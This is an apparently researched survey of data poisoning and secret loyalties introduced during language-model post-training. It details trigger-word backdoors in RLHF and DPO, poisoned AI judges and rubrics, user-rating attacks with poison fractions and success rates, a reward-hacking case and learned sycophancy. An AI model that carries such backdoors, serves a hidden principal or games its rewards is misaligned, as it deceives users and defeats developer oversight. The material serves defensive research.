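# Data poisoning and hidden loyalties introduced during post-training of language models

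## How post-training works, and what poisoning and secret loyalty mean

Developers train a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. During post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, by giving it example answers to imitate and rewarding some of its own answers over others. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data or feedback to change what a model learns. In post-training, someone can tamper with the example answers, people's ratings, the models that grade answers and the programs that check results. This may give the model a behaviour that its developer does not know about. In the most serious case, that behaviour is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person,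 company or state.

Post-training teaches a language model to answer a question and stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does before post-training when given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on new varieties of plants.

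### The pipeline, step by step

Few developers publish their post-training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released every dataset for Olmo 3, a family of open models from late 2025, along with the intermediate and finished versions of the models. Larger and newer systems use the same kinds of data in different proportions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developer assembles prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the model's weights until it assigns those answers a higher probability. Weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 examples, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Other models now write much of this material. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used about 2.25 million examples for the larger reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025).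 Some of the prompts came from logs of people talking to a chatbot, and many more came from public collections of mathematics and programming problems. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. Answers written by another model can contain more than the solution to a problem, so the team removed examples that mentioned other model developers and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

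The developer then collects preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model typically writes two answers to one prompt and a person, the annotator, marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. The annotator may have a lot of influence. Rando and Tramèr (2023) note in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that in a public Anthropic dataset, the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked its two answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the annotator with a language model, called the judge.

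Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning models without having a person or a judge model compare the answers. They paired an answer from Qwen 3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B and labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. They filtered the preferred answers for topic and for traces of other models' identities but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that even a wrong answer makes a useful contrast.

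Labels cover only the answers that somebody compared. To score new ones, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number, r. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Here x is the gap between two answers' scores, so the absolute level of the scores doesn't matter. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training shifts the scores so that the answers labelled "better" receive higher probabilities.

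Under the formula, each label pushes the score gap in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model had given that label. Suppose A leads B by three points. A label favouring A produces a push of 0.05, and a label favouring B produces a push of 0.95 in the opposite direction. One false label on a clear case can therefore temporarily outweigh many honest ones, though the honest ones normally prevail because there are more of them. A label that disagrees with the reward model is not suspicious in itself, since a reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on untampered data matched the human labels on only 73% of test pairs.

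Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It keeps the same formula, but the score r(A) now measures how much more probable answer A is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. Training on a pair therefore makes the model itself more likely to write the winner, relative to the loser. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) explains that DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training. A tampered pair thus affects the model directly, and the developer has no separate reward model to inspect.

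The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF the score comes from the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from a verifier, a program that checks the answer against a key or a set of tests. Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts for their reasoning models. A program compared mathematics results with a reference answer, returning 1 or 0, and ran the model's code against test cases for programming problems. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so a judge model, Qwen3 32B, gave those responses a score between 0 and 1. One training run can therefore combine verifiers with AI feedback, and even the verifiable part depends on reference answers and tests that somebody had to supply. For several of the programming collections,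 a model also generated the tests, and the team kept a problem if its sample solution passed more than 80% of them.

Many developers now run this stage with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in its *DeepSeekMath* paper. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

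Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. For example, a group might have sixteen attempts, each with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure has −0.26, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all sixteen succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

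In one variant, Ettinger and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always too hard or too easy for the model. This lowers the advantage of the lone success in the example to 0.94, which is still far above the rest of its group.

The balance between the stages has shifted towards reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a short round of SFT followed by reinforcement learning that cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. Each step used 1,568 prompts with sixteen attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. The programming tasks came from public GitHub code, requests by Xiaomi employees, public datasets and licensed data vendors. For office-style tasks, the grader was a copy of MiMo from the end of SFT, so a flaw introduced during SFT could also be present in the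 model that assigns rewards.

Post-training can continue after a model is released. The Olmo team trained its larger reasoning model for 750 steps of reinforcement learning, released it, and then continued to 2,300 steps on the same prompts to make Olmo 3.1. The model's score on the team's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. This was an improvement, but it shows how much an update can change a model that people have already examined. Updates can also add the public as a new source of training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that where developers train models on users' "thumbs up" ratings, an attacker could prompt a model to give slanted answers and then rate them highly.

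### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning can make a model worse or bias its answers regardless of the input. It can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be an odd word, a topic, or a sign that the model is working inside a particular organisation's code. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model passes ordinary tests, which rarely contain the trigger.

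Two numbers describe most poisoning experiments. The poison fraction is the share of the training data that the attacker has tampered with. It needs to be read alongside the number of tampered items, because datasets differ in size. About 200 tampered items made up 0.5% of the preference data in one of Rando and Tramèr's experiments, but around 2% of the smaller training sets in *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. It means little without a baseline, because a clean model sometimes misbehaves too. Before any poisoning, five models scored between 9% and 25% on Guo and colleagues' harmful requests with the trigger present.

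Bad behaviour after training is often an accident. In reward hacking, for example, a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and training then reinforces the shortcut. In one case from *MiMo-V2.6*, a model that had to repair a fault in pytest, a Python testing tool, installed a newer release and read the code that already fixed it. Copying such a fix can pass the tests without the model repairing anything itself. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Xiaomi's engineers cleaned up the training environments, cut off network access and set the reward for confirmed cases to zero. A poisoner could deliberately create or exploit the same kind of gap between what the developer wants and what the checker measures.

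Preference data can also instill unwanted behavior without an attacker. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement that flatters the user) more than doubled during DPO, and that the behavior persisted through RLVR. Response pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less of it than pairs that simply contrasted a strong model's response with a weak model's. The developers had not asked for flattery. An investigator with only the finished model would have trouble telling such an accident from a subtle attack, because the two differ in intent.

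Poisoning also differs from misleading a finished model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training without changing its weights, whereas a backdoor is part of the weights, so copies of the model contain it too. An attacker can combine the two by planting a backdoor whose trigger works as a ready-made jailbreak, an attack that Rando and Tramèr studied.

Not every deliberate change to a model counts as poisoning or a secret loyalty. A company may download an open model, retrain it to recommend the company's own products, and tell its customers so. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". If an employee adds the same training examples without permission, the change is unauthorized. If the chief executive orders the change and hides it from users and auditors, it is in a sense authorized but still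 secret. The training method could be identical in all three cases.

### Why reinforcement learning is a different target

In SFT, an attacker who controls an example chooses the exact answer the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the attacker can influence only the prompts and what gets rewarded. Rando and Tramèr expected this to make RLHF harder to poison, because their attacker could submit prompts and mislabel the pairs that trained the reward model, but could not label the answers that came later. The model also has to produce the wanted behaviour on its own before a reward can strengthen it. If the behaviour appears in one answer out of a thousand, a group of sixteen attempts will contain it only about 1.6% of the time, and a group without it gives GRPO nothing to amplify. If the attacker uses a prompt that makes the behaviour more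 common, the advantage formula works in the attacker's favour while the behaviour is still rare. Training then searches for wording that earns the reward, though the attacker can't control what that wording is.

### Secret loyalty and possible attackers

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody discloses this to the people who run, audit or use it. That actor is called the principal. For example, an assistant asked to compare home insurance might favour one insurer whenever two offers are close, because someone working for that insurer tampered with its training. Secret loyalties differ in whether they are always active or need a trigger, and in how freely the model chooses ways to serve the principal.

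A secret loyalty must be both intended and concealed. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody installed a loyalty, although users would have seen much the same behaviour if somebody had. An instruction to favour the developer is not a secret loyalty either if it appears in a published specification. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats this as an overt loyalty, which public scrutiny and market pressure might be able to address.

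The possible attackers, each with access to different parts of the pipeline, include:

- an annotator who writes prompts or labels answers, or a user whose ratings feed into later training;
- a data vendor that sells examples, tasks or tests;
- an insider at the developer, from a junior engineer to the chief executive;
- a state, which may break into the developer's systems or recruit someone who works there;
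- a terrorist organisation, which Banerjee and Aarne also list;
- another AI system, for instance one that helps to train its successor and tries to pass on its own goals.

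## Poisoned human preferences

An annotator can plant a hidden behaviour in a model using only prompts and false labels. In the attack that Rando and Tramèr tested in 2023, the annotator writes a harmful request containing a secret word and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as the better one, while everyone else labels honestly. If the attack works, the finished model still refuses harmful requests unless they contain the secret word.

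The false labels first have to change the reward model, so that its judgement reverses only when the trigger is present:

without the trigger: r(safe answer) > r(harmful answer)

with the trigger: r(harmful answer) > r(safe answer)

For the attack to succeed, reinforcement learning must then transfer this reversal to the language model, including for requests that the attacker never wrote. Rando and Tramèr could disrupt the reward model by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, but they needed to poison about 5% to change the finished language model.

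### How 212 labels create a second rule

Rando and Tramèr used a public Anthropic dataset of 42,537 pairs of answers, in which annotators had picked the less harmful answer in each pair. To simulate a malicious annotator, they added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapped the labels. Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset meant changing 212 pairs.

Without a trigger, more than 42,000 honest labels would outweigh 212 false ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits a group of similar pairs is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favour the safe answer. If honest annotators favour the safe answer in 90% of pairs, the gap is 2.20 points. An attacker who reverses 0.5% of the labels at random lowers p to 89.6% and the gap to 2.15, which hardly changes the reward model.

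The 212 poisoned pairs are only 0.5% of the data, but they are the only pairs that contain the trigger word, so no honest label contradicts them. Within this group only 10% of the labels favour the safe answer, and the best-fitting gap is −2.20. The reward model can learn to prefer the safe answer on ordinary pairs and the unsafe one when the trigger appears, without fitting the ordinary pairs any worse. The poisoned prompts cover many subjects and have little in common except the trigger, which probably explains why the model ties the reversal to the word rather than to a topic.

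Rando and Tramèr trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta. The table gives the percentage of about 2,200 test pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
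| 0% | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Averaged over the two reward model sizes, accuracy on pairs with the trigger fell from about 75% to 44% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and to about 30% at 4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same, so a developer running the usual tests would notice nothing. The reversal was nearly complete at 5%. The 7B model then agreed with people on 28.2% of pairs with the trigger, while a model that normally agrees on 73% would agree on 27% if it reversed every judgement.

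The choice of trigger made little difference at this stage. Six other strings worked about as well, including one of only a single token, the unit of text a model reads. Poisoning only the most blatantly harmful conversations did not make the attack more efficient.

### Why the finished model is harder to change

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train chat models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method common in RLHF at the time. In simplified form, PPO maximises:

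reward − β × (distance from the SFT model)

The distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved since supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how much this movement lowers the reward.

They tested the models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes once the poison fraction reached 5% and was stronger at 10%. One prompt asked whether to run over a person who was blocking the user's car. The 13B model at 5% poison replied "Sorry, what was the question again?" without the trigger and said yes with it.

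Several things make the attack harder at this stage. The attacker no longer controls the answers, and a model that has learned to be harmless seldom writes a harmful answer that could earn the reversed reward. At 0.5% poison, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, while harmless behaviour earns reward on the other 199, and the distance penalty discourages large changes to the model. The reward model's preference for harmful answers is also weaker at low poison fractions. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the attack is also harder because annotators disagree so often that RLHF already has to tolerate many wrong labels.

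At a poison fraction of 3%, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts but worked after two, though less well than at 5%. That fraction was also enough when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but the resulting backdoor extended only weakly to other subjects.

Rando and Tramèr complicated the 5% figure by also leaving the poisoned conversations in the supervised fine-tuning data. They did this for simplicity and say the attack works without it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two stages separately on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 8B. In the 1.7B model, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs without poisoning the fine-tuning data did not produce a meaningful backdoor after PPO.

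Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples that trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% before preference training. Clean PPO then brought the rate close to zero. When they poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs, the backdoor survived PPO. This fits the explanation above that the poisoned examples make the model more likely to write harmful answers when the trigger is present, so the poisoned reward model has harmful answers to reinforce.

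An attacker who can reach only the preference data may therefore need to poison more than 5% of it, while one who can also reach the fine-tuning examples may need less. The experiment also weakens one of Rando and Tramèr's conclusions. They found that poisoned fine-tuning alone did not create a backdoor that worked on new prompts, and they credited reinforcement learning with spreading the behaviour. In this experiment, the backdoor created by the 90 poisoned refusals worked on held-out harmful questions before any reinforcement learning.

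### Is DPO easier to poison?

DPO has no separate reward model for the attacker to get past, and published figures suggest that attacking it takes much less poisoned data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, reports that an attacker must poison about 5% of the preference data for RLHF with a reward model, but as little as 0.5% for DPO.

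These two figures are for attackers with very different knowledge. The lower one comes from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the same 42,537 pairs. When they chose pairs at random, attacking DPO required poisoning 4% to 5% of them, about the same as for PPO. Choosing the pairs with the most influence on training lowered this to 0.5%, but required a copy of the target model already trained on clean data.

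Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, carefully selected, made the Llama model's triggered answers about as harmful as poisoning 4% at random. GPT-4 rated the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5, and after five passes through the data the averages were 3.42 and 3.43, compared with 2.26 when 0.5% were poisoned at random. But the influential pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An outside annotator would have trouble finding these pairs, but someone who runs the training would not. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attacker in that position, a training platform that reverses labels on a chosen topic in its customers' data.

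DPO still appears to be the easier target. Carefully selecting the examples to poison did not help Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model offers some protection. In Sanderson and colleagues' 1.7B model, poisoning a random 2% of the DPO data alone gave a 100% attack success rate, whereas poisoning 5% of the reward model's data alone failed. Also poisoning 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data reduced the DPO poison required to 1% or less.

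Replacing DPO with a related training method offers limited protection. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared DPO with four such methods on Llama 2 7B. The attack caused average damage of 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, the most resistant alternative, which is designed to reduce overfitting to the preference labels. The damage was 28.6 points with rDPO, which is designed to cope with noisy labels. This suggests that protection against random labeling errors does not carry over to deliberate poisoning.

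Selection works so well against DPO partly because reversing a label has a predictable effect on the training signal. An honest label pushes the score gap by 1 − P, where P is again the probability that the model already gives to the honest label, and a reversed label pushes it by P in the opposite direction. Reversing a label therefore changes the push by 1, whatever the value of P. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified, log-linear form of DPO. Each reversal changes the training signal by a fixed amount in a direction that depends on the two answers, so an attacker can in principle calculate the combined effect of many reversals in advance. Predicting the finished model's behavior is harder, and the attacker can only use pairs that are already in the dataset.

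The poison fractions used in experiments are not minimum requirements. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a mathematical method that can reduce the number of reversed labels an existing attack needs to produce the same reward function. However, a model that learns a poisoned preference may not fully act on it. In a test with 10% poisoned pairs, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote themselves.

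### Less obvious behaviours and triggers

An attacker may want something less conspicuous than harmful answers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made a model write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. Their attack, RankPoison, reverses labels without changing the prompts. They reversed 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset and trained LLaMA-7B with a reward model and PPO.

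The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one in 73.1% of cases, compared with 57.1% when the team reversed labels at random among suitable pairs. Average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, less than the 13.7% that random reversals produced. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole dataset. It has about 330,000 entries, so 5% could mean about 16,500 labels.

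They also tried to limit the effect to questions beginning with "How". Answers to those questions were longer than the clean model's in 70.2% of cases, but so were 54.4% of answers to other questions. The backdoor affected these other questions too, perhaps because "How" is a common word. Honest annotators had labelled many pairs containing it, so the attacker did not control all the labels in that group.

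In a commercial and political version of the attack, Fu and colleagues rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's preference pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They added a short, ordinary sentence to the prompts as the trigger. After DPO, they measured how much more often each model mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

The results varied widely across 22 models. Averaged over the four targets, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5B, 31 at 7B, 78 at 14B and 54 at 32B, while in the Yi family the larger model was slightly more resistant. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32B, so it is unclear how far the results apply to much larger systems. Most models behaved almost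 normally without the trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison fraction from 0.01% to 5%. They found a roughly straight-line relationship between the fraction, r, and the logarithm of how often the target appears, f. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B, the fit was:

log f = 154r − 7.4

If the formula uses natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.7. This is evidence against a threshold below which poison has no effect. But the formula is only a rough guide, since at 3% poison it predicts far fewer mentions than the team found in its main experiment.

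The choice of trigger mattered much more here than it had for Rando and Tramèr's reward models. In Llama-3-8B, the ordinary sentence raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points, while an odd word raised them by 97. A trigger that blends in may therefore be weaker, though an odd word is easier for a developer to notice.

Some backdoors respond to triggers that never appeared in training. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues labelled prompts with a year and poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for those years, and also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, but stayed near 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had learned something close to "after 2023", so a defender who removed one exact trigger would not have removed the backdoor.

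Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, built a backdoor triggered by emotional tone. The model gives harmful answers when a violent request comes with an expression of anger, however it is worded. An angry user can trigger the backdoor by accident, so the attack doesn't need an accomplice who knows a password. The team had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry messages and chose a varied set for the poisoned pairs.

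After DPO with 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests with angry messages it had not seen in training, and 85.6% with 10% poisoned. When the trigger was a single odd word instead of an angry tone, the rates were 47.8% and 51.2%, roughly 24 and 34 points lower. The poisoned models also answered 24% to 28% of normal inputs harmfully, so the harmful behavior was not fully confined to inputs with the trigger.

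The attack worked almost as well with a separate reward model and PPO as it did with DPO. For Gemma-2B at 1% poison, success on unseen triggers was 57.3% with PPO and 61.7% with DPO. At 10% poison, it was 69.2% with PPO and 76.0% with DPO. These gaps between PPO and DPO are much smaller than the comparison between 5% and 0.5% implies. Dutta and colleagues followed Rando and Tramèr's pipeline and also put poisoned data into supervised fine-tuning, which may have helped the attack survive PPO.

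### What ordinary users can change

A chatbot user has less power than an annotator, because the user can choose the prompt and rate the answer but cannot write the answer or decide what it is compared with. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether upvotes and downvotes are enough to teach a model false information.

The main obstacle is that a user can't upvote a statement the model never makes. The team therefore used prompts that left the model about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then upvoted the false answers. GPT-5 produced the unwanted answer in about 43% of samples with this kind of prompt, so the prompting step works on a strong model, but the training experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model.

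The model was trained with KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from individual good or bad ratings instead of pairs. Of the 2,000 ratings in the dataset, 200 were poisoned. In one test, the attacker tried to convince the model that an invented animal was real. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the false claim rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that users would later ask. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

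The effect on facts was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it reverted to its original answer. Even with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 poisoned ratings, the model's code turned off a security check on web connections in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make it more likely, whereas a new fact has to displace existing knowledge.

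The training method also mattered. With DPO, the same data for the invented animal had an effect of about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to KTO, but it is far below 51% to 65%. A small group of users could plausibly shift a preference that the model already shows to some degree, but the evidence that they could teach a widely used chatbot a new falsehood is weak.

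For large services, it matters whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned ratings or a fixed share. Hillel and colleagues' test with false news points to a fixed number. In that test, 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a clear effect, and poisoning still succeeded 73% of the time when there were 100 clean ratings for every poisoned one. Clean ratings on other subjects do not contradict the false ones, just as honest labels without the trigger did not contradict the 212 reversed labels.

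Rando and Tramèr took the opposite view because two passes over data with 3% poison exposed the model to more poisoned examples than one pass at 5%, yet the attack worked less well. However, their test repeated the same prompts and did not vary the number of different poisoned pairs independently of their share. The stages may also differ, because a reward model can learn a separate rule for a small group of pairs, while in reinforcement learning the model has few chances to try the behaviour if the trigger is rare.

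### How realistic are the assumptions?

The strongest attacks need control over both the prompt and the label. In Anthropic's dataset the same annotator controlled both, and Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could give the two jobs to different people. If the developer assigns the jobs independently and at random, an attacker who controls a share s of the annotators would control both jobs in only s² of the pairs. The attacker would then need about 7% of the annotators to poison 0.5% of the data, and about 22% to poison 5%.

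An annotator could instead wait for a trigger that occurs naturally, such as an angry prompt, and reverse the labels, but honest annotators would be labelling angry prompts too. In the earlier example, where honest labels favour the safe answer 90% of the time, the attacker would have to control the labels on more than half of the angry prompts before the reward model's preference reversed. Dutta and colleagues avoided this difficulty by adding angry messages to the prompts, which again requires control over the prompt.

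Without a trigger, the attack requires far more poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to reverse about 25% of the labels, even when choosing them carefully, to make a DPO model generally harmful, and they call this impractical.

Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and does not check the annotators. If the developer uses new prompts, the trigger may never appear at that stage, and training then cannot reinforce the behaviour. The data in their experiments did not come from the models under attack, so a real attacker, who could adjust prompts after seeing the model's responses, might do better.

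Someone can sometimes bias a reward model without a trigger or false labels. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied a coordinator who decides which people rate which items. In one experiment, 104 people each rated the safety of three chatbot responses. The coordinator used their past ratings to send each response to people likely to call it unsafe, while keeping everyone's workload and the gender balance fixed. A model trained on these ratings, all of them truthful, marked 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past ratings.

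The effect depended heavily on the data. In a second split of the same dataset, the figures were 5% and 0%, and in a larger experiment the estimated shift was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues trained only models that score responses and did not train assistants, so they did not test whether the bias would survive reinforcement learning. Checking whether each label is honest would not expose this kind of steering, and they recommend that auditors also examine who rated what.

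## Hidden traits passed on by AI judges

A human annotator usually labels only part of a preference dataset, so honest colleagues can outvote a malicious one. But a judge model may supply every label or score in a training run. Any bias it has then affects all the feedback, and there may be no independent labels to check it against. An attacker can introduce a bias by changing the judge's instructions, training data or weights. Researchers have produced large changes in judges' verdicts this way, but mostly modest changes in the models trained on those verdicts.

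### How a verdict becomes a training update

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model replaced crowdworkers in labelling which answers were less harmful, while people still labelled helpfulness. The developer gives this judge a multiple-choice prompt containing a question, two answers and a written principle for choosing between them. The judge doesn't have to write anything. As *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) explains, the developer takes the probability the judge gives each answer and trains a reward model to match it. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

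Training a reward model on a judge's probabilities passes on more of the judge's bias than training it on plain labels. If P is the reward model's probability and q is the judge's, the push on the score gap is q − P instead of 1 − P, so the reward model settles where P equals q. Suppose a bias raises the judge's probability for one kind of answer from 0.60 to 0.63. The judge still picks the same winner, so anyone checking its choices would see no change, but the best-fitting score gap grows from 0.41 to 0.53.

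The judge can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. For open-ended tasks the developer may supply a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the usual way of combining the decisions:

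score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

If a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, a long, accurate answer scores 0.75 and a short, inaccurate one scores 0.25. If somebody raises the weight for brevity to 4, the scores become 0.43 and 0.57, and training now favours the inaccurate answer, even though the judge has made the same decisions about both answers.

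### Changing the judge's instructions

Developers often revise rubrics and usually check a new version by measuring how well the judge agrees with human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, looked for rubrics that pass this check but mislead the judge elsewhere. Their attacker could edit the rubric but not the judge's weights or the answers. They used Qwen3-14B as the judge and had another model rewrite the rubric repeatedly. They accepted only versions that did at least as well as the original on benchmark examples, then picked the one that did the most damage on a second set of conversations.

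The worst case was for harmlessness, where the judge's agreement with people rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second set. Random guessing would give about 50%. For helpfulness, the largest fall was from 61.9% to 52.4%.

Reading the rubric may not reveal the problem either. Human reviewers and two language models compared the original and altered rubrics without knowing which was which, and tended to prefer the altered ones. Under one altered rubric, staying out of a conversation counted as the safest course, and the model trained on the resulting labels began to refuse harmless requests.

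Ding and colleagues traced the bias into trained models by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B on the judge's labels. A separate judge preferred the model trained under the altered rubric to the one trained under the original in 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference. When the harmlessness training data also included benchmark conversations, the figure on benchmark prompts was only 23.9%, even though the judge that labeled the data had passed its benchmark check.

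Having three different judges vote recovered at most 3.7 percentage points of the lost agreement, probably because all three were following the same bad rubric. Adding a second benchmark cut the largest helpfulness loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 but did not reduce the 27.9-point loss on harmlessness. A developer who finds such a loss can't assume sabotage, because rubrics generated without any feedback on their performance also lowered agreement on helpfulness, from 61.9% to 57.2% on the same conversations.

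### Poisoning the judge's data and weights

Some developers train their own judges on examples of graded answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to grade answers from 1 to 5. They planted a backdoor by adding a rare word to some training examples and giving those examples the top grade. They also trained a second model to put the rare word in every answer, so the attacker in this experiment controls both the judge and the model being evaluated.

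Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data roughly tripled the second model's average grade, from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave it the top grade 81% of the time. That result assumes an attacker who can choose which examples to alter. Tong and colleagues compared this attacker with two weaker ones at a poison fraction of 10%:

| What the attacker controls | Example | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|
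| Text of some examples | Web pages planted for later collection | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| Text and grades | A malicious annotator | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Text, grades and choice of examples | Someone who supplies the judge's weights | 1.51 | 4.90 |

Tong and colleagues call the last case weight poisoning, because whoever offers a ready-made judge for download controlled everything that went into it. Even in this case, they created the backdoor through training data and did not edit the weights directly.

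Subtler triggers gave uneven results. When the attacker had an annotator's access, a distinctive writing style raised the grade to 4.62, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%, which a developer might well notice. A particular sentence structure raised the grade only from 1.38 to 1.70.

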